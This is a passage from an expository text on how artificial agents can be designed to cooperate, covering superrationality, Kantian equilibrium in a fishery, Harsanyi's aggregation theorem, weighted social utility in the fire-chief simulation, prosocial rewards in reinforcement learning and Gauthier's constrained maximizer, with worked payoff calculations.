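**Proof.** Suppose $P(g) = s$. Consider all the games that differ from $g$ only in which agent holds which position. Let $Q$ choose $r$ in $g$, choose the matching version of $r$ in each swapped game, and agree with $P$ in every other game. In these games, an agent in position $i$ gets $u_i(r)$ under $Q$ instead of $u_i(s)$ under $P$, which is never a loss. In one of them the agent holds position $k$, where it gains. So every agent rejects $P$.

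The swaps matter when some players are indifferent. Suppose $r$ gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 3 and 4, while $s$ gives them 3 and 2. An agent that considered only its own payoff as player 1 in this game would have no reason to prefer $r$. If it judges the procedure over both positions, it has a reason to prefer $r$, because it would get 4 instead of 2 as player 2. Even if it never plays as player 2, it loses nothing by switching from $s$ to $r$.

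In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem rules out joint defection. It allows outcomes where one agent exploits the other, but two agents that share a procedure ordinarily can't reach those in a symmetric game, so only joint cooperation remains.

**Corollary.** Agents with common rationality choose a game's jointly best outcome if one exists. An outcome is jointly best if it is at least as good for every player as any alternative, and each alternative is worse for at least one player.

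The corollary follows because every other joint move is then worse for some players and better for none. It selects High in Hi-Lo, where case analysis gave no answer. An agent with common rationality compares a procedure that picks High in both positions, which yields 2, with one that picks Low in both, which yields 1, so it doesn't need to forecast the other player's move separately.

The theorem often allows several outcomes. In the Stanford researchers' game from the previous section, case analysis led the agents to payoffs of 2 and 2. The theorem excludes that outcome because both agents do better in another, which gives them 3 and 5. It allows both the 3 and 5 outcome and the one agent 1 likes best, which gives them 4 and 1, so the agents need another way to choose between these two.

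### Choosing a procedure before knowing one's role

Ginsberg's *Decision Procedures* treats the choice of a procedure as a game. Each agent picks a procedure, and the agent's payoff is its expected utility across all the games it may face. Ginsberg proved, under two assumptions, that common behaviour, in which all the agents use the same suitably chosen procedure, is Pareto optimal in this larger game.

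- All the agents expect the same distribution of games.
- None of the games has an ambiguous symmetry. A game has one if the players' positions are interchangeable but the best joint move requires them to act differently.

The assumption about distributions does more than it may seem to. Each time $n$ agents play a game, exactly one of them holds position $i$. If all of them have the same chance of holding it, that chance must be $1/n$. An agent's expected payoff in game $g$, when everyone uses $P$, is therefore

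$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(P(g)).$$

Dividing by $n$ doesn't change which procedure ranks highest, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff will want the procedure $P^*$ that maximises the players' total payoff in every game. The second assumption ensures that a single procedure can produce the joint move with the highest total.

$P^*$ is Pareto optimal. It achieves the highest total payoff in each game, so no combination of procedures, alike or different, can give the agents a higher sum of expected payoffs. A combination that made one agent better off and none worse off would raise that sum, so no such combination exists.

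In the game whose two outcomes have payoffs (4, 1) and (3, 5), $P^*$ picks (3, 5). An agent that plays each position half the time averages 4 from that outcome and 2.5 from the other.

The economist John Harsanyi had used nearly the same calculation in the 1950s to define impartial judgement about society. In order to be fair, his chooser imagines having an equal chance of being each person in a society, and so ranks social arrangements by average utility. Ginsberg's agent can reach the same result without any concern for fairness, because it actually expects to play each role equally often. However, it loses this reason to rank by the average if it learns which role it will usually have. Both calculations also require a common scale of utility, so Ginsberg's agent has to assume that whoever holds a given position values the outcomes there as it would.

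Ginsberg illustrates the method with two processors that share one accelerator, a device that speeds up a computation. The accelerator cuts the time for the first processor's task from 6 units to 2, and for the second's from 4 to 1, so each processor has its own reason to request it.

If only the first processor requests the accelerator, the two tasks take 2 + 4 = 6 units in total. If only the second does, they take 6 + 1 = 7. If neither does, they take 10. Two processors with common rationality can each work this out from the run times alone, so the first requests the accelerator and the second does without it, and they don't need to exchange messages.

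Now suppose that a processor can wait for the accelerator to become free. If the first processor uses it first, it finishes at time 2 and the second finishes at time 3, for a total of 5. If the second goes first, it finishes at time 1 and the first finishes at time 3, for a total of 4. The second processor should therefore go first, because its accelerated job is shorter and keeps the other processor waiting for less time. If only one of them could use the accelerator, the first processor should get it, because it would save more time (4 units against 3).

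$P^*$ is Pareto optimal but not a Nash equilibrium, because an agent whose partners all use $P^*$ could switch to a procedure that defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma and get 5 each time. Choosing a procedure is therefore also a Prisoner's Dilemma, at least for agents that choose independently. A designer who writes the software for every agent can install $P^*$ in all of them, but one who controls only a single agent has to assume that the other designers will reason as she does. This is the assumption of common rationality again, applied to designers instead of agents.

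### Kantian equilibrium in a fishery

The economist John Roemer has developed a related idea for choices about how much to do, such as how many hours to fish in a shared lake. Each hour one person fishes leaves less for the others, so people who choose their hours separately fish too much, a problem known as the tragedy of the commons.

Binmore's mother asked him what would happen if everybody behaved like that, and Roemer's agents ask themselves a version of her question. In the equilibrium that Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, defined, no agent would like everyone to change their contributions by the same factor. Write $e$ for the list of everyone's efforts and $V_i(e)$ for agent $i$'s payoff. Then $e$ is a Kantian equilibrium if

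$$V_i(e) \ge V_i(re) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every factor } r \ge 0.$$

The agents judge the result by their own preferences, which can be entirely selfish. Roemer (2012) stresses in *Kantian optimization* that the theory changes how people optimise and can leave their preferences unchanged.

In that paper he reports that if fishers keep what they catch, any such equilibrium in which everyone fishes is Pareto efficient. A short calculation shows why. Let $E$ be the total number of hours and $G(E)$ the total catch, with diminishing returns. Fisher $i$ fishes $e_i$ hours and takes home the share $e_i/E$ of the catch. If everyone's hours change by the factor $r$, this share stays the same, so the fisher compares values of

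$$u_i\!\left(\frac{e_i}{E}\,G(rE),\; r e_i\right).$$

At the equilibrium this is highest at $r = 1$, so its derivative there is zero:

$$e_i\left(\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x}\,G'(E) + \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial e}\right) = 0,$$

where $x$ is the fisher's catch and $e$ is effort. The fish that would just compensate the fisher for another hour therefore equal $G'(E)$, the fish that another hour adds to the catch of the whole lake. This is the condition for efficiency. A fisher who thinks only about changing his own hours uses a larger number than $G'(E)$, because some of the fish he would gain are fish that the others would have caught.

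Suppose there are two fishers, and the catch per hour is $12 - E$. Effort costs fisher 1 the equivalent of $e_1^2/2$ fish and costs fisher 2, who tires more easily, $e_2^2$ fish. The results are:

| | Hours of fishers 1 and 2 | Payoff to fisher 1 | Payoff to fisher 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.27 and 2.18 | 16.1 | 9.5 | 25.6 |
| Kantian equilibrium (same factor) | 3 and 1.5 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
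| Kantian equilibrium (same amount) | 2.53 and 1.89 | 16.0 | 10.8 | 26.7 |

With the same factor for everyone, the fishers reach the highest possible total. But fisher 2 gets less than in the Nash equilibrium, so not everybody would necessarily agree to move to an efficient outcome. Each fisher would also gain by fishing longer if nobody else did. Fisher 1 could raise his payoff from 18 to about 18.4, and fisher 2 hers from 9 to about 10.1.

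The last row uses a variant from Roemer's 2012 paper in which everyone adds or subtracts the same amount of effort. It is inefficient here because the fishers' shares of the catch would change if each worked an extra hour. It would be efficient if they split the catch equally instead of keeping what they caught. So the question "what if everyone did the same?" needs a definition of "the same", and the right definition depends on how the group divides its output.

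The most literal reading of "choosing alike" is that everyone takes the same action. Roemer (2018) calls the result a simple Kantian equilibrium. It is Pareto efficient if every agent's payoff always rises, or always falls, with the others' efforts, but it generally doesn't exist when preferences differ. If both fishers must fish for the same number of hours, fisher 1 would most like 2.4 and fisher 2 would most like 2, so no common number is best for both.

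The evidence that anyone reasons like this is thin. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied many small communities that manage shared resources without dividing them into private property. Roemer argues that if these communities arrive at efficient working times and people keep what they catch, they have found his multiplicative equilibrium. But he acknowledges that Ostrom gives no evidence that their members think in a Kantian way. People in a small community meet every day and can punish anyone who overfishes, so repeated play could explain the same behaviour.

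### Games in which the agents have to differ

Agents that choose alike do badly when success requires them to choose differently. Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma is an extreme case. A trillionaire writes to twenty people, offering a billion dollars to whoever replies by telegram within 48 hours. If two or more reply, nobody gets anything. The recipients cannot contact one another, and the winner is not allowed to share the money.

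If all twenty people reason identically to a definite answer, either twenty telegrams arrive or none do. They do better if each person rolls a twenty-sided die and replies only if one particular number comes up. If everyone replies with probability $p$, the chance of exactly one telegram is $20p(1-p)^{19}$, which is highest at $p = 1/20$. The chance that someone wins is then about 38 per cent, or a little under 2 per cent for each person.

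Someone whose die comes up wrong will be tempted to reply anyway, since she can't win otherwise. Hofstadter answers that a person who would do this never decided to abide by the die, and that if the others are like her, they will reply too. Even if everyone abides by the die, the group fails more than 60 per cent of the time, whereas twenty people who could draw lots together would never fail.

Ginsberg's assumption about ambiguous symmetry excludes this case. Two agents that must meet on one of two equally good channels have a similar problem, even though they need to match, because the corollary requires a single best outcome. Without a shared way to tell the channels apart, they can only pick at random and will match half the time. A shared label would solve both problems. For example, devices on a hospital ward could take turns in order of serial number, but only if their manufacturers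 had agreed on that rule beforehand.

The two processors could settle who got the accelerator because their run times differed and each knew both run times. The same shared procedure can go wrong if they disagree about whether waiting is possible. If the first processor thinks it is impossible and the second thinks it is possible, each concludes that it should go first, and they collide. If the beliefs are reversed, each leaves the accelerator to the other.

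Agents may also expect different roles. Suppose an agent in the earlier game, with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 3 and 5, expects to be player 1 with probability $p$. It can expect $1 + 3p$ from a shared procedure that picks the first outcome and $5 - 2p$ from one that picks the second, so it prefers the second as long as $p$ is below 4/5. The agents can therefore agree on a procedure even if their roles are somewhat unequal, but an agent that is player 1 nine times in ten will want a different procedure from its partner. Software that always acts for buyers and software that always acts for sellers may be in this position permanently.

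### Partners that use another procedure

Common rationality can be costly if the others don't share it. Suppose Hofstadter's six cooperators had all been superrational and had known that the other fourteen would defect whatever happened. They would have received $15 each by cooperating and $19 each by defecting. If $k$ of the twenty players are superrational and the rest are certain to defect, the superrational players get $3(k-1)$ dollars each if they all cooperate and $19 each if they all defect, so cooperating pays more only if $k$ is at least eight.

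Superrational players also have no reason to cooperate with players who will cooperate regardless. If the rest of the twenty were certain to cooperate, the $k$ superrational players would each get $57 by cooperating and $(k-1) + 5(20-k)$ dollars by defecting. With ten superrational players, defecting would get each of them $59, so they would defect. With eleven, it would get each of them $55, so they would cooperate. The link between their choices gives them a reason to cooperate with one another, but each player's one letter counts against everybody, so they cooperate only when they gain more from cooperating with one another than they would from defecting against the rest.

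An agent that meets a single stranger can make a similar estimate. Let $q$ be the probability that the stranger uses the same procedure, and let $c$ be the probability that a stranger with some other procedure cooperates. If the agent treats its choice as linked to the stranger's only when they share a procedure, cooperating is better when

$$2q > (1-q)(1+c).$$

The threshold for $q$ is one third if all other strangers defect and one half if they all cooperate. With these payoffs an agent needs a way to estimate how likely its partner is to be similar, but it doesn't need to be certain. Researchers have studied giving agents a score for how similar they are.

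Doubts about what others will do can be harmful even when nobody has a reason to exploit anyone. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, imagined twenty former classmates in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who held back get nothing. Everyone does best if nobody pushes, and agents with common rationality would hold back, but Wolf said he would push without hesitation.

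A player who treats the others' choices as independent should hold back only if each of the other nineteen is at least 89 per cent likely to do so, since $0.89^{19}$ is just over one in ten. A small doubt about one classmate might not matter much, but a player who notices her own hesitation and thinks the others are like her will conclude that they are all hesitating, which gives her a much better reason to push. Hofstadter called this reverberant doubt. He suspected that a group of slower thinkers would be more likely than a group of sharp logicians to hold back and collect the $1,000.

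## The case for giving other agents' preferences weight

Superrational players lose their reason to cooperate once they doubt that the others are like them. An agent that cares about the other agents' payoffs can have a reason that survives this doubt. Suppose a designer gives agent $i$ the objective

$$V_i = u_i + w\,u_j,$$

where $u_j$ is the other agent's payoff and $w$ is the weight agent $i$ gives it. With $w = 0$ the agent ignores the other, and with $w = 1$ it counts the other's payoff as much as its own. The agent still does what is best by its own preferences and can still treat the other's move as fixed, so it remains individually rational. Binmore would say that it is simply playing a different game.

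In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 1's objective becomes:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 cooperates | $3 + 3w$ | $5w$ |
| Agent 1 defects | $5$ | $1 + w$ |

An agent that defects on a cooperator gains 2 and lowers the other's payoff by 3, so it prefers to cooperate if $w$ is above 2/3. An agent that defects on a defector gains 1 and lowers the other's payoff by 4, so the threshold in that case is 1/4. If both agents have the same weight, mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium when $w$ is at most 1/4, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when $w$ is at least 2/3.

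Between these values, concern for the other agent replaces the dilemma with a dispute over who gives way, because each agent prefers to do the opposite of the other. Two agents with $w = 1/2$ have one equilibrium in which the first exploits the second and another in which the second exploits the first, and their preferences don't determine which one they reach. They can also randomise, in which case each cooperates with probability $(4w-1)/(1+w)$, which is 2/3 here, and averages about 2.56 in the original payoffs.

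When the weight is above 2/3, cooperating dominates, so the agent doesn't need to predict what its partner will do or have a theory of how similar they are. But it also cooperates with partners that always defect, and then gets a payoff of 0.

### From joint benefit to a weighted sum

The idea of giving weight to other agents' preferences entered the design of artificial agents in the late 1990s, mostly through Nicholas Jennings and his colleagues in London. In *Towards a social level characterisation of socially responsible agents*, Jennings and Campos (1997) described agents that make their own decisions but supply resources to a larger community and draw on it. They reported good results for both the individual agents and the whole system. Their Principle of Social Rationality allows an agent to take an action if its joint benefit, which combines the agent's gain with the system's, exceeds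 its joint loss. David, Sichman and Coelho (1999) quote and criticise this principle in *On being responsible*. Kalenka and Jennings (1999), in *Socially Responsible Decision Making by Autonomous Agents*, tested a principle of this kind on agents that unload lorries at a warehouse.

The 1997 principle permits actions without ranking them, so an agent with several permissible actions needs something more. Hogg and Jennings (1997), in *Socially Rational Agents*, made a first attempt at a definition that balances the agent's needs against the system's. Two years later, Hogg and Jennings, in *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making*, gave a formula. Agent $i$ takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

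$$W_i(a) = \lambda_i\,u_i(a) + \lambda_{soc}\sum_{k \ne i}\hat u_k(a),$$

where $\hat u_k(a)$ is agent $i$'s estimate of agent $k$'s utility. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the choice, so $\lambda_{soc}/\lambda_i$ plays the part of $w$.

A designer could combine all this into a single utility function, but Hogg and Jennings kept the terms separate so that a designer can see why an agent helped and adjust it. An agent short of time can also leave some of its acquaintances out of the sum.

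### Harsanyi's theorem

Hogg and Jennings took the weighted sum from John Harsanyi, whose impartial chooser ranks societies by average utility. In 1955 he published a separate result, the aggregation theorem, which does without the imagined chance of being anyone. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, points out that its assumptions are standard ones in economics. Suppose an observer ranks lotteries over outcomes on behalf of a group, and that:

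- each member's preferences over lotteries fit expected utility theory;
- the observer's preferences do too;
- whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer.

**Theorem.** There are numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $b$ such that the observer's utility is $W = a_1u_1 + \dots + a_nu_n + b$.

**Proof.** By the third condition, two lotteries that give every member the same expected utility also have the same value for the observer. So $W$ is a function $f(u_1, \dots, u_n)$ of the list of members' utilities. If we choose between two lotteries at random, with any odds, each member's expected utility is the average of its values for the two lotteries, weighted by those odds, and so is the observer's. Hence $f$ takes a weighted average of lists to the same weighted average of their values, which makes it a weighted sum plus a constant.

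If the observer also prefers one lottery to another whenever some member prefers it and none objects, the weights are positive.

The theorem excludes more than it appears to. For example, it excludes an observer that wants to make the worst-off member as well off as possible. Suppose two members can either have a utility of 0.4 each for certain or toss a coin, with 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. The observer prefers the certain option because the toss will leave one of them with 0. Its preferences fit expected utility theory but go against what both members prefer. Some philosophers think the observer is right, and whether an agent should add up utilities at all is a question about fairness as much as about mathematics.

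Real agents won't meet the conditions exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the unanimity condition still leave the observer with something close to a weighted sum.

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that no such theorem could guarantee equal weights without first giving meaning to the scale of each person's utility. Multiplying $u_2$ by ten and dividing its weight $a_2$ by ten leaves the observer's ranking unchanged. Mongin adds that classical utilitarianism needs a further symmetry requirement, under which it makes no difference who holds which preferences.

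Economists and philosophers have also argued about whether the sum measures anything of moral importance. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the $u_i$ represent only choices between lotteries and may not measure how well off people are. Greaves replies in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before Harsanyi's theory, so he was entitled to give it one.

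For an agent's designer, the largest gap is that the theorem only covers how to rank outcomes on a group's behalf, so an agent could accept it fully and still act on $u_i$ alone. The theorem supports the form of Hogg and Jennings's formula, but the case for using the formula has to come from what happens when agents use it.

### Six fire chiefs

Hogg and Jennings tested giving weight to other agents' preferences in Phoenix, a simulation of forest fires in a park, and *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents* (2001) gives the fullest account. Six fire chiefs each protect one region and control one, two or three bulldozers. A single fire requires at most three. When a fire starts in its region, a chief can use its own bulldozers or ask to borrow from another chief. A borrowed bulldozer takes time to arrive and leaves the lender exposed if a fire starts in the lender's region. A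 refused request wastes time while the fire grows.

Each run had a random number of fires, from two to six, and the results for each setting are averages over twelve runs. The measure was the land lost by each chief and by the whole park.

The five attitudes they compared differ only in the two weights. A simple model shows what the weights imply. Suppose a loan would save the borrower $b$ acres and cost the lender $c$ acres in expectation, and ignore delays. The borrower wants the loan if $b > wc$, and the lender agrees if $wb > c$:

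| Attitude | Weights (own : others) | $w$ | Asks if | Lends if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | 1 : 0 | 0 | it gains at all | never |
| Selfish tendency | 0.75 : 0.25 | 1/3 | $b > c/3$ | $b > 3c$ |
| Balanced | 0.5 : 0.5 | 1 | $b > c$ | $b > c$ |
| Social tendency | 0.25 : 0.75 | 3 | $b > 3c$ | $b > c/3$ |
| Selfless | 0 : 1 | no limit | never | always |

A loan saves land overall exactly when $b > c$. Balanced chiefs make all of these loans and no others, and the park lost the least land when every chief was balanced. Selfish chiefs did worst because they kept sending requests that nobody would grant. The differences were largest when bulldozers were scarce and shrank when every chief had enough of its own.

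Selfless chiefs did better than selfish ones because they got on with fighting their fires. They did worse than balanced chiefs because, although all were willing to lend bulldozers, hardly any would ask for them, so bulldozers stood idle in one region while another burned.

One result doesn't fit the model. Hogg and Jennings report individual land losses for only one sample chief, and under the social tendency that chief lost a great deal of land when bulldozers were scarce. They explain that an extra bulldozer was so valuable that social chiefs asked for one anyway, and that the others judged they would lose too much by lending one. But chiefs that count others' losses three times over should ask less and lend more than balanced chiefs. The same attitude did well for the park as a whole. The sample chief's losses may be due more to something particular to that chief, or to errors in its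 estimates, than to the attitude.

The main result is also somewhat circular. The score for the park was the sum of everyone's losses, and balanced chiefs were trying to minimise that sum, so it would have been surprising if another attitude had beaten them. The experiment's real contribution is to show that rough estimates of the neighbours' utilities were good enough for the method to work.

Hogg and Jennings then made a quarter, a half or three quarters of the chiefs selfish. Selfless chiefs lost land quickly as the selfish share rose, because they granted every request they could. Balanced chiefs lost it more slowly, because they kept a bulldozer when they needed it more than the chief asking for it. A few selfish chiefs among selfless ones reduced the park's losses, because they asked for bulldozers that had been sitting idle. With more selfish chiefs, there were fewer lenders, and the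 losses rose again.

No fixed weight suited every situation, so the researchers added a controller that set a chief's weights, and which neighbours it considered, based on its bulldozers and the danger of the fire. In an emergency, the chief considered fewer neighbours and acted sooner. Chiefs with the controller lost less land than selfish or balanced ones, and in some settings the improvement was almost 50 per cent.

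In the last version, chiefs also learned which neighbours were worth asking. This reduced losses further, and faster learning helped most when each chief had a single bulldozer. Trying out many neighbours usually did harm, because some were far away and the fire spread while their bulldozers travelled. A lone learner among selfish chiefs gained little, since it could learn only not to ask. These later gains seem to come more from better information and quicker decisions than from more concern for others.

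### Agents with a conscience

In *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, Alyssa Glass and Barbara Grosz (2003) studied a different kind of concern, in which the agent values being a reliable member of its group. They simulated twelve agents that share 400 maintenance tasks a week for a year. Every week the agents receive a few hundred outside offers, which on average pay more than the group's tasks. An agent that accepts an offer abandons a group task. All the members share the cost, and the agent gets less valuable tasks later.

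Each agent also keeps a private score of "brownie points". If it turns down an offer, it gains the offer's value divided by the task's value. If it accepts, it loses the square of the task's value, divided by the offer's value. For example, an agent with a task worth 40 and an offer worth 80 gains 2 points by turning down the offer and loses 20 by accepting it. Its decision depends on a weighted sum of expected income and brownie points, each rescaled to be comparable.

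As the weight on brownie points rose, agents abandoned fewer tasks, and the group earned steadily more from its own work. But when the group had ten tasks in every time slot, total income, which includes the outside offers, peaked at a weight of about 0.3. Beyond that, agents turned down offers worth more than the harm their leaving would have done. When there were only two or six tasks per slot, total income was highest with no brownie points, perhaps because more colleagues were free to take over an abandoned task.

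Glass and Grosz still advise against a weight of zero, because agents then abandon the most tasks. That is a good reason if the group's work has to get done, but it doesn't show that a higher weight raises the agents' combined income. Brownie points reward loyalty whether or not it helps, while Hogg and Jennings's formula includes the effects on other agents. An agent that cared about those effects would abandon a task when doing so made everyone better off.

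### Where the weight comes from

Critics can call $w$ an ad hoc altruism factor, a number that a designer raises until the agents cooperate. The threshold of 2/3 comes from the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. If an agent could get 10 by defecting on a cooperator, it would gain 7 and the other would lose 3, so only a weight above 7/3 would stop it from defecting.

A weight of $w = 1$ has a rationale that covers every game, because an agent with this weight accepts a loss exactly when somebody else gains more. In the game with a temptation of 10, it would defect on a cooperator and raise the total from 6 to 10. A designer who wants the greatest total from a system can therefore set $w = 1$ without tuning it. But the designer of an assistant that works for one person can't justify this weight as easily, because the assistant would spend its principal's money whenever a stranger gained slightly more than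 the principal lost.

Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby (2008), in *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents*, object to any group objective imposed from outside. In their theory, an agent's preferences can depend on what the others prefer, and the group's preferences emerge from these links. Suppose one agent chooses the model of a shared car and another chooses the colour. The second agent gives red a weight of 0.7 and green 0.3. The first gives a convertible 0.8 if the other wants red and 0.3 if it wants green. The numbers combine as probabilities do, so a red convertible scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for the pair, and a convertible of either colour scores 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 for the first agent. This lets an agent give way only when the other cares, which a fixed weight on a fixed payoff can't express. But the designer has to supply many more numbers, and each can look as ad hoc as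 $w$.

### Knowing and comparing utilities

The formula also requires agent $i$ to know what the others want, and how much. Hogg and Jennings concede that an agent can't know this in practice and has to estimate it from past dealings. They think the calculation is feasible for tens of agents but not for thousands.

An agent with $w = 1$ can underestimate everything at stake for the other agent by a quarter and still cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it then acts as if $w$ were 0.75. If it underestimates by half, it acts as if $w$ were 0.5, which is in the range where each agent wants to do the opposite of what the other does.

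Comparing utilities is harder than estimating them. The fire chiefs could compare theirs because they all measured success in acres. Two companies' agents have no such unit, and if they report their own utilities, each gains by exaggerating, since an agent that multiplies all its figures by ten gets ten times the weight. Money or time saved can serve as a common unit, but choosing one also determines how much each agent's needs count.

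David and colleagues would have agents reason here about goals instead of utilities. They argue that an agent can more easily see that an action serves other agents' goals than work out which action maximises those agents' utility. One of their rules lets an agent adopt another's goal if it knows that one of its own actions would achieve it. This saves a great deal of computation, but a fire chief couldn't use it to decide which of two burning regions should get the last bulldozer, since both neighbours have the same goal.

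### When both agents defer

Two selfless agents with one free transmission slot leave it empty, because each cares only whether the other's data arrives and so holds back. They are like two people who each insist that the other go first through a door.

Agents that care about others more than themselves can also face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each of two agents can do the other a favour that lowers the giver's payoff by 2 and raises the receiver's by 1. If each agent weights the other's payoff at $w = 3$ times its own, doing the favour adds 3 − 2 = 1 to its objective whatever the other does. Both do it, and each gets a payoff of −1 instead of 0. The result is also worse by their altruistic objectives, since each values it at −1 + 3 × (−1) = −4 instead of 0. This illustrates the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's point that people can do worse by individually pursuing any goals, selfish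 or not.

With $w = 1$, neither agent would do the favour. Both would be maximising the same total, and a move that raises this total whatever the other agent does can't leave them jointly worse off. They would still have to decide which of them gets the transmission slot, because the total is the same whichever one sends.

### Prosocial rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, so a designer can make it care about others by adding their rewards to its own. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a rule from behavioural economics that penalises unequal results instead. For two agents it is

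$$U_i = u_i - \alpha\max(u_j - u_i, 0) - \beta\max(u_i - u_j, 0),$$

where $\alpha$ measures dislike of being behind and $\beta$ dislike of being ahead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting on a cooperator is now worth $5 - 5\beta$, so mutual cooperation is stable if $\beta$ is at least 2/5. Cooperating with a defector is worth $-5\alpha$, which is always worse than 1. Unlike an agent with a high $w$, this one doesn't let itself be exploited, but mutual defection remains stable as well.

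Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two simulated worlds. In one, apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clean a river, and more agents cleaned when they disliked being ahead of the others. In the other, apples grow back slowly where agents pick too many. Disliking being behind helped more there, because agents with that dislike punished those that overpicked. One such agent was enough to improve the group's result.

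*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates the smallest exchange of rewards that aligns individual and collective interests, and applies the method to three simulated worlds in which agents learn. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if each agent keeps a share $s$ of its payoff and gives the rest to the other, cooperating with a cooperator yields 3 and defecting yields $5s$, so each can keep at most 60 per cent. The 40 per cent given away is two thirds of what the agent keeps, which equals the earlier threshold for $w$. A transfer also avoids one difficulty with altruism, since an agent that receives part of the other's reward doesn't need to estimate the other's utility.

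### Games where caring isn't enough

Concern for others can help agents cooperate when each doubts that the other will. In Binmore's Stag Hunt, where joint cooperation pays 4 each but a lone cooperator gets 0, a selfish player should cooperate only if the other is at least 2/3 likely to. For a player with $w = 1$, a probability of 1/6 is enough. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, found that making even one learning agent care about its partners' rewards made groups more likely to reach the good outcome. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, however. Two players with $w = 1$ who each expect the other to defect will both defect, because their payoffs total 4 if they do and 3 if only one of them cooperates.

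In Hi-Lo, concern for the other agent makes no difference. The two agents always receive the same payoff, so the objective $u_i + wu_j$ is just $(1 + w)u_i$, which multiplies every payoff in the matrix by the same factor. Both matches remain equilibria, and High is still the better choice only if the other agent picks it with a probability above 1/3. The agents already want the same outcome, and wanting it more doesn't give either of them a reason to expect the other to pick High.

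## The case for a disposition to cooperate with cooperators

An agent that gives enough weight to other agents' payoffs cooperates even with partners that always defect. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier described an agent that avoids this without needing to care about anyone else. His constrained maximizer cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even when defecting would give it a higher payoff, and defects against the rest. Gauthier argued that a self-interested agent would choose to be a constrained maximizer rather than a straightforward maximizer, which always makes the move that is best for itself.

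David Gauthier was replying to the Fool, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who asks why he should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) describes Hobbes's own answer as political because it relies on a sovereign who enforces agreements. Gauthier wanted to convince the Fool without relying on a sovereign.

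If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, two constrained maximizers in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate and get 3 each. A straightforward maximizer makes the best move open to it in every game but gets only 1 with any partner, because constrained maximizers recognise it and defect, and other straightforward maximizers defect anyway.

This argument doesn't need repeated play. Two constrained maximizers cooperate even if they know they will never meet again, whereas Grim and Tit for Tat sustain cooperation only if the players care about future rounds. Gauthier's agent takes others' dispositions as fixed and asks which disposition would serve it best, rather than assuming, as Hofstadter's players do, that others will choose as it does. Which disposition is best depends on what others can see of the agent's disposition.

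### How visible a disposition has to be

Parfit noticed that an early version of the argument assumed people were transparent to one another. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier responded by supposing people are translucent, meaning others can identify their dispositions fairly accurately but not with certainty.

Constrained maximizers will then sometimes miss a chance to cooperate and sometimes cooperate with a defector. To work out when their disposition still pays, Gauthier scaled the payoffs so that exploiting a cooperator gives 1 and cooperating with a defector gives 0. The other quantities are:

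- $u''$, the payoff when both cooperate, and $u'$, the lower payoff when neither does;
- $p$, the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate;
- $q$, the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one fails to recognise it, while the other recognises and exploits the constrained maximizer;
- $r$, the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

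*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) gives the expected payoffs of the two dispositions:

$$\text{constrained:}\quad u' + rp(u''-u') - (1-r)q\,u'$$

$$\text{straightforward:}\quad u' + rq(1-u')$$

Both start from $u'$, which an agent gets when nobody cooperates. A constrained maximizer gains $u''-u'$ whenever it cooperates with another, and loses $u'$ whenever a straightforward maximizer exploits it. A straightforward maximizer gains $1-u'$ whenever it exploits someone. Subtracting and dividing by $rq(u''-u')$ shows that the constrained disposition pays more when

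$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1-u'}{u''-u'} + \frac{(1-r)\,u'}{r\,(u''-u')}.$$

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second comes from the constrained maximizers' losses to exploiters and grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

With $u' = 1/3$ and $u'' = 2/3$, the right-hand side is $2 + (1-r)/r$, or $1 + 1/r$. If half the population are constrained maximizers, they must be more than three times as likely to recognise one another as to fall victim to a straightforward maximizer. If they are exactly three times as likely, for example with $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.2$, both dispositions have an expected payoff of 0.4. If only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, $p/q$ must exceed 11. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give a threshold of $1.5 + 1/(2r)$, which is 2.5 when the population is evenly split.

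If straightforward maximizers never exploit anyone, the constrained disposition yields more expected utility as long as there is at least one other constrained maximizer to meet. If $p$ and $q$ are equal, it never does, because the right-hand side is always above 1.

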